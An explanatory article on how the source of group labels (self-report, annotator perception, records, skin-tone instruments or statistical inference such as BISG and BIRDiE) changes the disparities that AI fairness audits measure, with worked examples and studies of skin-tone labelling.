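# How the Source of Group Labels Changes the Results of AI Fairness Audits

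## Group labels and where audits get them

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether the system works as well, or decides as favourably, for one group of people as for another. The auditor runs the system on people from each group and compares the results, which requires a group label for every person, such as a race, a gender or a skin type. Labels can come from the people themselves, an observer, existing records, a device measurement or a statistical model's prediction. These sources often give the same person different labels, so the disparity an auditor reports (the difference between groups in errors, scores or outcomes) depends partly on where the labels came from.

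### Gender Shades

In 2017, one of the best-known audits, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

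Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labeled the parliamentarians by gender and skin type without asking them anything. They assigned gender from each person's name, title or prefix (such as Mr or Ms), and photograph, and used "female" and "male" to mean people whom others perceive as women or men. They also gave each face a type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist set the final type. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one step.

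The three services got the gender wrong for these shares of each group:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

This pattern was not visible in overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. To check whether poor photographs from some countries explained it, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the portraits from South Africa, which had the most consistent pose and lighting. Among these, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

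*Gender Shades* (2018) suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the services' training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) supports this explanation. In its experiments, changing a face's skin colour while holding everything else fixed barely affected the classifiers' answers. The skin type label had identified the people whom the services failed, but skin colour itself probably did not cause the errors.

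The figures in the table are out of date, because all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) credits these releases to the publication of results group by group. By August 2018, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups on the same portraits had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.52 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM. The improvement was narrow, however. *Saving Face* (2020) reports gaps of half a point or less for Microsoft and Amazon on gender classification, which outsiders had publicly audited, but large gaps on the same companies' other face-analysis tasks.

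In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it was immediately closing gender inference to new customers and giving existing customers a year to stop using it. General-purpose models now perform the same task. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four of them on faces from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos for testing AI systems across groups, and they identified gender correctly 95% to 99% of the time. On the collection's second version, one of the four, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, was correct 48.8% of the time, which is about chance.

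### Five sources of a label

A label's provenance is where it came from. A *self-reported* label comes from the person it describes, who usually picks it from a list. Participants in Casual Conversations, for example, stated their own age and gender. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) expect self-reporting to give the most accurate labels. They also expect it to give the fewest, because many people will not share this information unless they have some reason to trust the purpose.

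A *perceived* label comes from an observer, as both labels in Gender Shades did. Observers can label a whole dataset without the cooperation of the people in it, but they can't determine some traits, such as sexuality, from a photograph of a face. Caption writers may also label people unintentionally by using words like "woman" or "he", which an auditor who has only captions can search for. However, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* that an annotator may write "female doctor" for a woman but just "doctor" for a man. The captions then mention gender mainly where the annotator found it surprising.

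A *recorded* label is an entry in an administrative file, such as the race field in a hospital's patient records. The patient may have filled it in, or a clerk may have guessed it from the patient's appearance, and the file may not show which. Often the field is blank. Andrus and Villeneuve note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but state and local agencies frequently left it out.

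An *instrument* measures the body directly. The usual example is a melanometer, which shines visible and near-infrared light on the skin and records how much is reflected. It works only when the person is present, which rules it out for most sets of photographs.

An *inferred* label is a prediction, such as an estimate of a loan applicant's race from surname and place of residence. Inference carries the greatest risk of inaccuracy among the methods Andrus and Villeneuve compare. It is still extremely common because it is cheap and because, in many fields, the law forbids companies from asking for a sensitive trait but not from using an estimate of it to look for discrimination.

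A single dataset can take its group labels from different sources. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) note in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that Casual Conversations pairs self-reported gender with skin tone judged by outside annotators. An auditor who uses such data to report error rates for "darker-skinned women" is defining the group partly by self-report and partly by annotators' judgment.

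### What a label stands for

A label's provenance, or how it arose, is separate from what it describes. A column headed "race" or "gender" may record a person's identity, how other people see that person, or a physical trait such as skin colour, and the heading alone may not show which.

Suppose Dana identifies as Black, as her parents do, and says so on every form, but strangers usually take her for white. Her self-reported label is Black and her perceived label is white. Both are correct, because the first describes the group she considers herself part of and the second describes how people respond to her. If a lender's model marks down applicants from historically Black neighbourhoods and Dana lives in one, an auditor studying how the model treats Black borrowers should count her as Black. If a video-interview system marks down people who look Black, Dana avoids the penalty, and an auditor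 who labels her Black puts an unharmed person in the harmed group. A melanometer reading of her arm would measure her skin tone, but neither audit needs that measurement. Using a label that doesn't fit the audit's question introduces errors that can shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured disparity.

Several guides make similar distinctions between self-reported and assigned labels. Andrus and Villeneuve consider assigned labels useful where discrimination is likely to be based on how people look. Schumann and colleagues recommend self-reported labels for studying how a model interacts with its users' identities, and labels from outside annotators for studying how it performs across people of different appearance. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) asks practitioners to distinguish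 clearly between perceived and actual characteristics. Bogen adds that some audits concern depictions rather than people. When an audit covers faces in image search results, for example, the auditor may have nobody to ask for a self-reported label.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats gender as a matter of self-identification and cites a 2019 test in which commercial face services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not label non-binary people at all. An audit that uses perceived labels can miss such failures, because when the annotators and the software misread a person's gender in the same way, the audit counts the software's answer as correct.

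There is a case against using identity labels when the relevant trait is physical. Buolamwini and Gebru rejected grouping by race because skin varies widely among people who share a racial identity, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. The case is even stronger for the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Melanin, the skin's main pigment, absorbs some of that light, so pigment is the trait to measure if skin colour is the suspected cause of error. Yet in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review from the US Food and Drug Administration, Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) find that recent studies mostly sorted patients by race or ethnic origin, which tracks melanin only moderately well.

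### Scales for skin colour

The **Fitzpatrick scale** began in 1975 as a questionnaire about sunburn, when doctors treating psoriasis with a drug followed by ultraviolet light needed to choose a safe first dose for white patients. According to Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, people rated how red their skin was 24 hours after their first unprotected sun exposure of the summer, and how tanned it was after seven days. The answers sorted them into types I to IV. Dermatologists later added type V for brown skin and type VI for dark skin, but assigned these by colour or ethnic origin instead of by reaction to the sun, so the scale mixes two kinds of label. It also has no agreed colour chart, as Vasudevan and colleagues observe, so an annotator who picks a Fitzpatrick type from a photograph has no standard shade to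 match. Buolamwini and Gebru used the scale as a scientifically based starting point, knowing that it leaned towards lighter skin, with three of its six types available for people whom others see as white.

The **Monk scale** is meant to record the skin tone that an onlooker sees. Ellis Monk, a Harvard scholar of social perception and inequality, designed its ten shades to cover a wider range of skin tones than Fitzpatrick's six types without giving annotators too many to choose from; Felix von Luschan's older chart has 36. Annotators pick the closest match to the person in the picture from a set of colour swatches, shown as flat patches or shaded spheres. In a pilot, Schumann and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, found that dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing, as they would in a clinic. Photographers judged the skin in the picture, so the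 team hired them.

The **individual typology angle**, or ITA, is a calculation. Cosmetic scientists devised it in the early 1990s to classify skin colour and to follow how it changes with tanning. It starts from two numbers in a standard colour space: L, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b, which rises as a colour gets yellower. Then

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

and the result is an angle in degrees, higher for lighter skin. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an ITA of about 53°, and skin with L = 35 and the same b has an ITA of −45°. Many melanometers report the angle directly. Software can also compute it from the pixels of a photograph, but then it depends on the lighting and the camera as well as on the skin, which is why Schumann and colleagues think it less reliable for everyday images.

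### How audits measure a disparity

A **gap in error rates** is one group's error rate minus another's. Calculating it requires knowing the right answer for each case. In Gender Shades, IBM's service had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. The gap depends on how the error rate is defined. Gender Shades describes its rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of the service's "female" classifications that were wrong, but its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of women whom the service classified as men.

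Hall and colleagues explain why differences in precision should not be confused with differences in true and false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that a system catches, and the false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags. Precision, also called positive predictive value, depends on how common positives are in the test set, while the other two rates do not. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives in each of two groups. If half the images in the first group and a tenth of those in the second are positives, its precision is 90% for the first group and 50% for the second. This 40-point gap comes from the make-up of the test set, since the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups.

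A **gap in average outcomes** is the difference between what groups received on average. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Auditors can measure it without knowing whether each decision was correct. The gap may reflect real differences between applicants as well as the model's treatment of them.

An **outcome ratio** divides one group's rate by the other's. The lender's ratio is 50/60, or 0.83. Had it approved 12% of men and 2% of women, the gap would still be 10 points but the ratio would be 0.17, so the two measures can rank the same pair of lenders differently. Medical researchers often prefer ratios. Vasudevan and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Black patients were three times as likely as white patients to have a low blood-oxygen level that the pulse oximeter showed as normal. Ratios become unstable when the lower rate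 is close to zero. In Gender Shades, IBM's ratio between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is about 116, but the men's rate of 0.3% comes from a single misclassified man. The ratio is undefined for Microsoft, whose lower rate was zero.

**Behavioural consistency** means that a system answers the same request in the same way whatever group the user, or the person in question, belongs to. To test it, an experimenter changes only the sign of group membership and compares the answers. In *Implicit Biases in Large Vision-Language Models in Classroom Contexts*, Baldwin (2025) had a model rate identical written excerpts on four criteria in four teaching contexts, changing only the photograph of the teacher. Race and gender each gave 16 comparisons, and 18 of the 32 showed bias. Such a test does not depend on any real teacher's identity. The experimenter chooses a face expecting it to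 be seen as Black or female, and has to check separately whether the model sees it that way.

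## What mislabelling does to a measured gap

Almost every audit has some labels that are wrong for the audit's question. An auditor studying how a lender treats Black borrowers makes this error by labelling Dana "white". Each error moves one person's result into another group's average. The effect on the measured gap depends on how many people move, how large the groups are, and whether the people who move have unusual results.

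### The mixture formula

Suppose an auditor compares an AI system's error rates for two groups, A and B. The people labelled B include some true members of B and some true members of A. The auditor counts the errors among all of them and divides by their number, so the measured rate for label B is

(share who are truly A × error rate of those people) + (share who are truly B × error rate of those people)

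This is accounting, and it holds for any labels. One further assumption makes it useful: within each true group, people with wrong labels have the same average result as people with right ones. The A members labelled B then have A's true error rate, and the measured rate is a weighted average of the two true rates. With any number of groups,

m(j) = Σ w(j,k) × μ(k), summed over all true groups k

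Here μ(k) is the true average of group k, m(j) is the measured average for label j, and w(j,k) is the share of people with label j who truly belong to group k. The confusion matrix is a table of how many members of each true group received each label. Dividing each count by the total number of people with that label gives w(j,k).

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) derive the same result for regression, a standard method in US fair-lending analysis, in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. A regression estimates how far each group's outcomes are from those of a reference group, usually white people, with other factors held fixed. When race is the only factor and some race labels are wrong, each group's estimate is the mixture above. White people are the largest group in most US data, so many of the people wrongly labelled as a minority are white, which pulls the minority estimates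 towards the white average. This can happen even when the great majority of labels are right.

With two groups, the formula reduces to one multiplier. Let a be the share of people labelled A who truly are A, and b the share of people labelled B who truly are B. Subtracting one measured average from the other gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is 1 when every label is right and less than 1 otherwise. Random labels make it 0. It is negative, which reverses the measured gap, only if the labels are worse than random.

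### Three worked cases

**Equal groups, random errors.** Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the system fails for 10% of A and 20% of B. A labeller mislabels 10% of each group at random. The people labelled A are then 900 from A, with 90 failures, and 100 from B, with 20 failures, so their failure rate is 11%. The people labelled B have 180 + 10 failures in 1,000, or 19%. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*.

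**Unequal groups, random errors.** Now suppose A has 9,000 people and B has 1,000, with the same failure rates and the same labeller. The people labelled A are 8,100 from A and 100 from B, and their failure rate is 830 in 8,200, or 10.1%. The people labelled B are 900 from B and 900 from A, and their failure rate is 270 in 1,800, or 15%. The measured gap is about 4.9 points. The labeller still labels 90% of each group correctly, but A is so much larger that a tenth of it makes up half of the people labelled B. An auditor who knows only that the labels are 90% accurate cannot work out how much the errors have shrunk the gap.

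**Equal groups, with labelling errors that depend on the outcome.** Both groups have 1,000 people again, and this time the system fails for 10% of each, so there is no gap. The labeller mislabels a fifth of A's failures, 20 people, as B and labels everyone else correctly. The people labelled A now have 80 failures in 980, or 8.2%, and the people labelled B have 120 in 1,020, or 11.8%. The measured gap is about 3.6 points, although 99% of the labels are correct.

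The same kind of error can reverse a real gap, making the wrong group appear worse served. If the system fails for 12% of A and 10% of B, and a fifth of A's failures are again labelled as B, the measured rates are 9.8% for A and 12.1% for B.

The mixture formula assumes that, among people who truly belong to the same group, the label is unrelated to the outcome. This holds in the two cases with random errors. In the third case, wrong labels went only to people for whom the system had failed, so the A members labelled B had a failure rate of 100% instead of A's 10%. Errors that break the assumption in this way are called *differential*.

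Differential error can arise even when the labeller is careful and unbiased. A dark, blurred photograph can cause errors by both a face classifier and the annotator who judges the person's skin tone, so their errors fall on the same people. Inferred race has a similar weakness, because neighbourhood affects both the guess and many of the outcomes that auditors study. In Xin and colleagues' insurance data from North Carolina, errors in inferred race were correlated with the part of the price that race did not explain, and some gaps were larger than with self-reported race.

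### More than two groups

With three or more groups, even random labelling errors can create a gap between two groups whose true rates are equal. Suppose three groups of 1,000 have failure rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, and the labeller swaps 100 random members of the second group with 100 random members of the third. The measured rates are then 10%, 12% and 28%. The first two groups now appear to differ by 2 points because the second includes people from the third.

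The total variation between groups is calculated by squaring each group's distance from the overall average, multiplying by the group's size and adding up the results. Xin and colleagues prove that random mislabelling cannot increase this total if each group keeps its expected size and any two groups exchange equal numbers of people. They do this by writing the mislabelling as a matrix and showing that, under these conditions, none of its eigenvalues is larger than 1 in absolute value.

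The same result follows from a shorter argument that needs neither condition. By the mixture formula, each labelled group's average is a weighted average of the true groups' averages. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so a labelled group's squared distance from the overall average is at most the weighted average of the true groups' squared distances. Multiplying both sides by the number of people with each label and summing over the labels gives the labelled groups' total on the left. On the right, each person contributes the squared distance of their true group once, which gives the original total. The errors must still be unrelated to the outcome, because the argument uses the mixture formula.

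### When the label is a probability

Many auditors have no group labels and use a statistical guess. The best-known method in the United States is BISG, which combines a person's surname and place of residence into a probability for each race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways to turn these probabilities into a gap. The *thresholded* estimator gives a person a race only if its probability exceeds some cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops everyone else. The *weighted* estimator keeps everyone and splits each person between groups. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A's average and 0.3 in B's.

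Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up town of two neighbourhoods. The high-income one has 70 applicants from A, the advantaged group, and 30 from B. The low-income one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows each applicant's neighbourhood but not their race. The first two lending policies in this table are theirs. The third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped, and the fourth removes the link between neighbourhood and approval.

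| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High-income: 70% of A, 80% of B. Low-income: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| High-income: 80% of A, 70% of B. Low-income: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| 80% of A and 60% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

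Gaps are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

With a 50% cut-off, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as B, so it reports the difference in approval rates between the two neighbourhoods. Where income drives approval, this exaggerates the racial gap, because B applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, who do well, count as A, and A applicants in the low-income neighbourhood, who do badly, count as B. Where neighbourhood makes no difference to approval, as in the last row, the errors are random and the mixture formula applies. Each labelled group is 70% correct, so the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and the 20-point gap shrinks to 8 points.

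The weighted estimator has a single source of error, which is any difference in treatment between people of different races in the same place. By splitting each applicant according to the neighbourhood's make-up, it assumes that the approval rate within a neighbourhood is the same for both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its error for group A's average is

−(average covariance, within each place, between belonging to A and being approved) / (share of the population in A)

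So it understates the gap when A applicants do better than their B neighbours and overstates it when they do worse. It is exact when neighbours of different races do equally well, as they do under the all-or-nothing policy in the first row.

Chen and colleagues then tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include the applicants' self-reported race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers guessed race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, an area of a few thousand people. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and overstated them more at higher cut-offs. The weighted estimator understated those gaps, because in most tracts lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants,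 who tend to live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimator could overstate or understate the gap, and the weighted estimator's error was very small.

The thresholded estimator has two weaknesses. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants it discarded from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off was more accurate only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, which Chen and colleagues warn may not happen elsewhere. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally, and critics complained that the method exaggerated disparities. The mortgage results support that complaint for thresholded labels, but they also show that the same probabilities can understate a gap when auditors use them as weights.

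Replacing a probability of group membership with a single label also makes the margin of error unreliable. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) studies regressions on *calibrated* probabilities, where 70% of the people given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. A regression on these probabilities recovers the true gap without attenuation if they are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for true group and the other measured factors. Replacing each probability with a hard label, the most likely group, generally loses this property and distorts some comparisons between groups far more than others. In the paper's main simulation, the confidence interval from hard labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

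### Why proxies alone may not determine the gap

A better formula cannot always correct the estimate, because the data may not contain enough information to determine the true gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two files. One records decisions and proxies such as surname and address, but not race. The other, typically the census, records race and the same proxies but not decisions, so neither file has both race and decision for the same person.

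For each value of the proxy, the auditor can draw a two-by-two table with race across the top and the decision down the side. The two files together supply the row and column totals, which leave one of the four cells free to vary. Each possible value of that cell fits the data equally well but gives a different racial gap. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap is undetermined unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption. The proof covers gaps in approval rates, true and false positive rates, and precision. Collecting more data does not help, because the result holds even when the auditor knows every total exactly.

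In the town of two neighbourhoods, one policy has a true gap of 10 points. The auditor knows that 70 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood are A and that the lender approved 73. Between 43 and 70 of those approved must be A, because only 30 applicants are B and only 70 are A. In the low-income neighbourhood, 30 applicants are A and the lender approved 27, so between 0 and 27 of those approved are A. Across the town, A's approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. The lender approved 100 people in all, so B's rate falls from 57% to 3% as A's rises across that range. The auditor can conclude only that the gap lies between 14 points in B's favour and 94 points in A's. Under the all-or-nothing policy, the same calculation gives exactly 40 points, because neighbourhood perfectly predicts the decision.

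Kallus and colleagues propose that auditors report this range instead of a single number. Their formulas give the narrowest range the data allow, with a confidence interval to account for limited samples. If the range excludes zero, that is evidence of a disparity, and it does not depend on any untestable assumption about how race and outcome are related within a neighbourhood. A wide range suggests that the proxies are too weak to support a conclusion.

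Kallus and colleagues computed ranges of possible gaps for 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, using county, income or both to stand in for race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and all included zero. Requiring that people with similar incomes be treated similarly narrowed the range only slightly. The ranges were narrow in a second case, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race very well. Surnames are stronger evidence of race than county or income, so BISG, which uses surnames, might have given narrower ranges for the mortgages, but the public file did not allow that test.

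With ordinary proxies, bounds on the gap reflect the real uncertainty but are often too wide for an auditor to act on. A narrower estimate requires an assumption and is only as reliable as that assumption.

### BIRDiE and its assumption about surnames

The weighted estimator assumes that among people with the same surname in the same place, race has no connection with the outcome. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) argues that this rarely holds, because race affects much of life in ways that a name and an address don't capture. The paper proves that if one group does better than another within every combination of surname and place, the weighted estimator understates the gap.

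An alternative called BIRDiE allows race to affect the outcome directly, but assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. For party registration, the weighted estimator assumes that white and Black voters named Smith in one area are equally likely to register as Democrats. BIRDiE instead assumes that white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas in that area are equally likely to do so, which is much easier to believe.

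Under this assumption every surname supplies an equation. Suppose that in one town 80% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 20% are white, and that 80% of them are registered Democrats. For another surname, 10% are Black and 90% white, and 45% are Democrats. Writing B and W for the Democratic shares among Black and white residents,

0.8B + 0.2W = 80

0.1B + 0.9W = 45

The solution is B = 90 and W = 40, a gap of 50 points. With 100 people of each surname, the weighted estimator would give 76.1% for Black residents and 51.4% for white residents, a gap of about 25 points. It understates the gap by about half because it treats everyone who shares a surname as equally likely to be a Democrat.

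Real data have thousands of surnames and only a handful of racial categories, so there are many more equations than unknowns. Solving the equations directly can still give impossible answers, such as negative rates, when few people share a name. McCartan and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can use data from other areas to help estimate rates in areas with little data.

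North Carolina's voter file records self-reported race, so it can be used to check BIRDiE's estimates. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most widely used BISG-based estimator gave 24.1 points, while BIRDiE, starting from the same probabilities, gave 48.5, an error about 80% smaller. This is strong evidence, but only for one outcome in one state. Party registration also suits the method, because a surname is unlikely to affect it except through race and ethnic background.

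The assumption fails if someone acts on the surname itself, for example when an employer discriminates by name or a campaign uses a list of surnames to choose whom to mobilise. It also fails when a racial category is too coarse. "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, among others, whose surnames differ and whose incomes may differ too, so an Asian person's surname can predict the outcome. McCartan and colleagues offer a way to reduce this error using outside information about which names belong to which ethnic groups.

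An audit of an algorithm may call for either assumption, depending on the algorithm's inputs. If a hiring model reads applicants' names, surname can affect its output directly, so BIRDiE's assumption is doubtful. The weighted estimator would work there if the auditor's race probabilities account for everything the model reads. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that when the proxies include all of a model's inputs, race cannot explain anything more about its output. If a credit model never receives the surname but uses income and debts that the auditor cannot observe, BIRDiE is the safer choice. McCartan and colleagues show that the two methods almost never agree, so an auditor has to choose between them.

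Both methods also need accurate, calibrated race probabilities. *ℓBISG* (2026), which estimates these from lists of names typical of each group, calls them essential under either method's assumption, though it considers BIRDiE's often the more credible. BISG takes its inputs from census tables for the general population, but the people in an audit, such as applicants for a particular loan, may have a different racial make-up. When place is linked to credit approval in its own right, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests dropping address and predicting race from surname alone. The estimates remain accurate with enough data but vary more from sample to sample.

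### Fair on the guess, unfair on the truth

A system can have no gap between guessed groups and still have a gap between the true ones. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. In both, a model predicts a score from a single feature x between 0 and 1, and there are two groups of equal size, here called P and Q. The fairness goal is for the scores to have the same distribution in both groups.

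In one example, 80% of P have x spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 20% have x between 0.75 and 1. For Q, 60% have x between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The best guess is that anyone with x up to 0.5 belongs to P and anyone above it to Q. To equalize scores between the guessed groups, a designer can add 0.3 to x for guessed P and subtract 0.2 for guessed Q. Scores in both guessed groups are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so an audit by guessed group finds no difference. But 40% of the true members of P score below 0.55, compared with 60% of the true members of Q.

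The cause is differential error. The P members guessed to be in Q all have x above 0.75. They score between 0.55 and 0.8, higher on average than the rest of P, whose scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. Moving them to Q changes both groups' averages in a way that random mislabelling would not.

The rule in the other example is fair when it uses the true group. P's values of x run evenly from 0 to 1 and Q's from 0.5 to 1, and the rule uses a different formula for each group to give both the same spread of scores. Because the law or missing data often keep the true group out of the rule's inputs, its operator uses the guess instead. The rule then treats anyone with x above 0.5 as Q, including half of P. This puts 25% of P and 50% of Q above a score of 0.625, whereas the shares are equal when the rule uses the true group.

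Generali Lince and colleagues call the general point folklore and say they could not find a proof of it elsewhere. Other researchers have shown that, under suitable conditions, a small gap on a proxy implies a small gap on the true attribute, but Generali Lince and colleagues think those conditions are often too strong to hold in practice. A small gap on guessed labels is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the auditor has checked, on at least some people, how errors in the guesses relate to the score.

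### Every correction needs a reference label

Such a check requires a sample of people for whom the auditor has both the convenient label and the one that counts as true. The auditor can use this sample to estimate the confusion matrix and correct the measured gap. In the case with groups of 9,000 and 1,000, the auditor would find that 98.8% of the people labelled A and 50% of the people labelled B are labelled correctly. The multiplier is 0.488, and dividing the measured gap of 4.88 points by it gives the true gap of 10 points. Auditors of advertising platforms and image generators use this kind of correction.

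The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. It also treats one label as the truth, and statistical methods cannot determine which label that should be. BISG's probabilities come from census answers, so they predict the race that people report for themselves. BIRDiE therefore estimates the gap between self-reported groups, even if the harm depends on how people look.

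Correcting a good estimate against the wrong reference label can make it worse. Suppose a video-interview system wrongly rejects 10% of the people who look like members of A and 20% of the people who look like members of B, whatever group they identify with. There are 1,000 people of each appearance, and a random tenth of each identify with the other group. The gap is 10 points by perceived label and, by the arithmetic of the first worked case, 8 points by self-reported label. An auditor who has perceived labels but treats self-report as the truth will see that a tenth of the labels disagree, conclude that labelling errors have shrunk the gap, and divide 10 by 0.8 to get 12.5 points. This is further from the self-reported gap than the uncorrected figure was, and it no longer matches the perceived gap either. The confusion matrix in this example is the same whichever label the auditor treats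 as true, so the auditor cannot use it to choose between them.

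## Skin tone labelled several ways on the same people

Skin tone is a good trait for testing how much the choice of label matters, because a device can measure it directly. Researchers can label the same people with the device, a questionnaire, a photograph and an annotator's judgement, and compare the results. Most studies of this kind show only that the labels disagree. A few also test whether different labels would change an audit's conclusion, and sometimes they would not.

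### Reading skin tone from photographs

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared labels for 345 volunteers, of whom 181 described themselves as Black and 164 as white. The study took place at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers measured the skin on both of each volunteer's cheekbones with a colorimeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. They also had more than 6,000 photographs of the same people, taken with many cameras over several years in the same room under standard office lighting. Software identified the facial skin in each photograph and averaged its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

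The colorimeter readings for Black and white volunteers barely overlapped. Guessing each volunteer's race from the reading, using a single cut-off, would be wrong about 10% of the time. With lightness from the photographs, the error rate was 32%, because the same person's lightness varied so much between pictures. A volunteer's lightest and darkest photographs differed by an average of 38 points for Black volunteers and 39 for white ones, about three times the 13-point difference between the two groups' averages.

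Different cameras caused much of this variation. Across all the photographs, the correlation between skin lightness measured from the photograph and by colorimeter was 0.45. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers used pictures from a single day and adjusted for each camera's average brightness. It reached 0.92 with one camera and a neutral grey background, because they could subtract the brightness of the background. So photographs can give good skin tone readings, but the pictures in most AI test sets come from unknown cameras in unknown lighting.

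Researchers who compute the individual typology angle (ITA) from pixels have had mixed results. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,329 patches of skin, about half with a mole or other lesion, on 64 patients at a New York cancer centre. They used a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and compared the ITA from the images with colorimeter readings of the same patients' lesion-free skin. Agreement between the two was 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical values. Three colorimeter readings of the same spot agreed at 0.98.

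Software can get skin tone wrong even from good photographs. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments* (Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2022) compared software and human ratings of 1,871 colour-corrected police photographs of African-American men against a grey background. On a six-tone scale from light to dark, software using the ITA averaged 4.2, while six human raters averaged 5.2. The software measured only the skin of the face, which often had bright reflections on the forehead, cheeks and nose. The raters saw the whole picture, so they may have used the shaded jaw and neck to judge the person's real tone. For one man with four photographs, the raters' combined score was always 5 or 6, but the software gave 4, 2, 4 and 4.

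Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, report much better results from standardised body scans of 214 patients in Munich. The shade that their software derived from the ITA matched the Monk label for 89% of faces and 92% of arms. But most patients had similar skin tones, so the software could score well by getting the common shades right. When every shade counted equally, accuracy fell to between 66% and 68%. The match with Fitzpatrick types was only 20% for faces and 0.5% for arms. The standardised scans probably explain part of the difference from the New York results. The Munich test was also easier, because it compared the software's answer with a broad category, while Weir and colleagues compared the software's answer with an exact reading.

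### When a skin tone effect looks like a race effect

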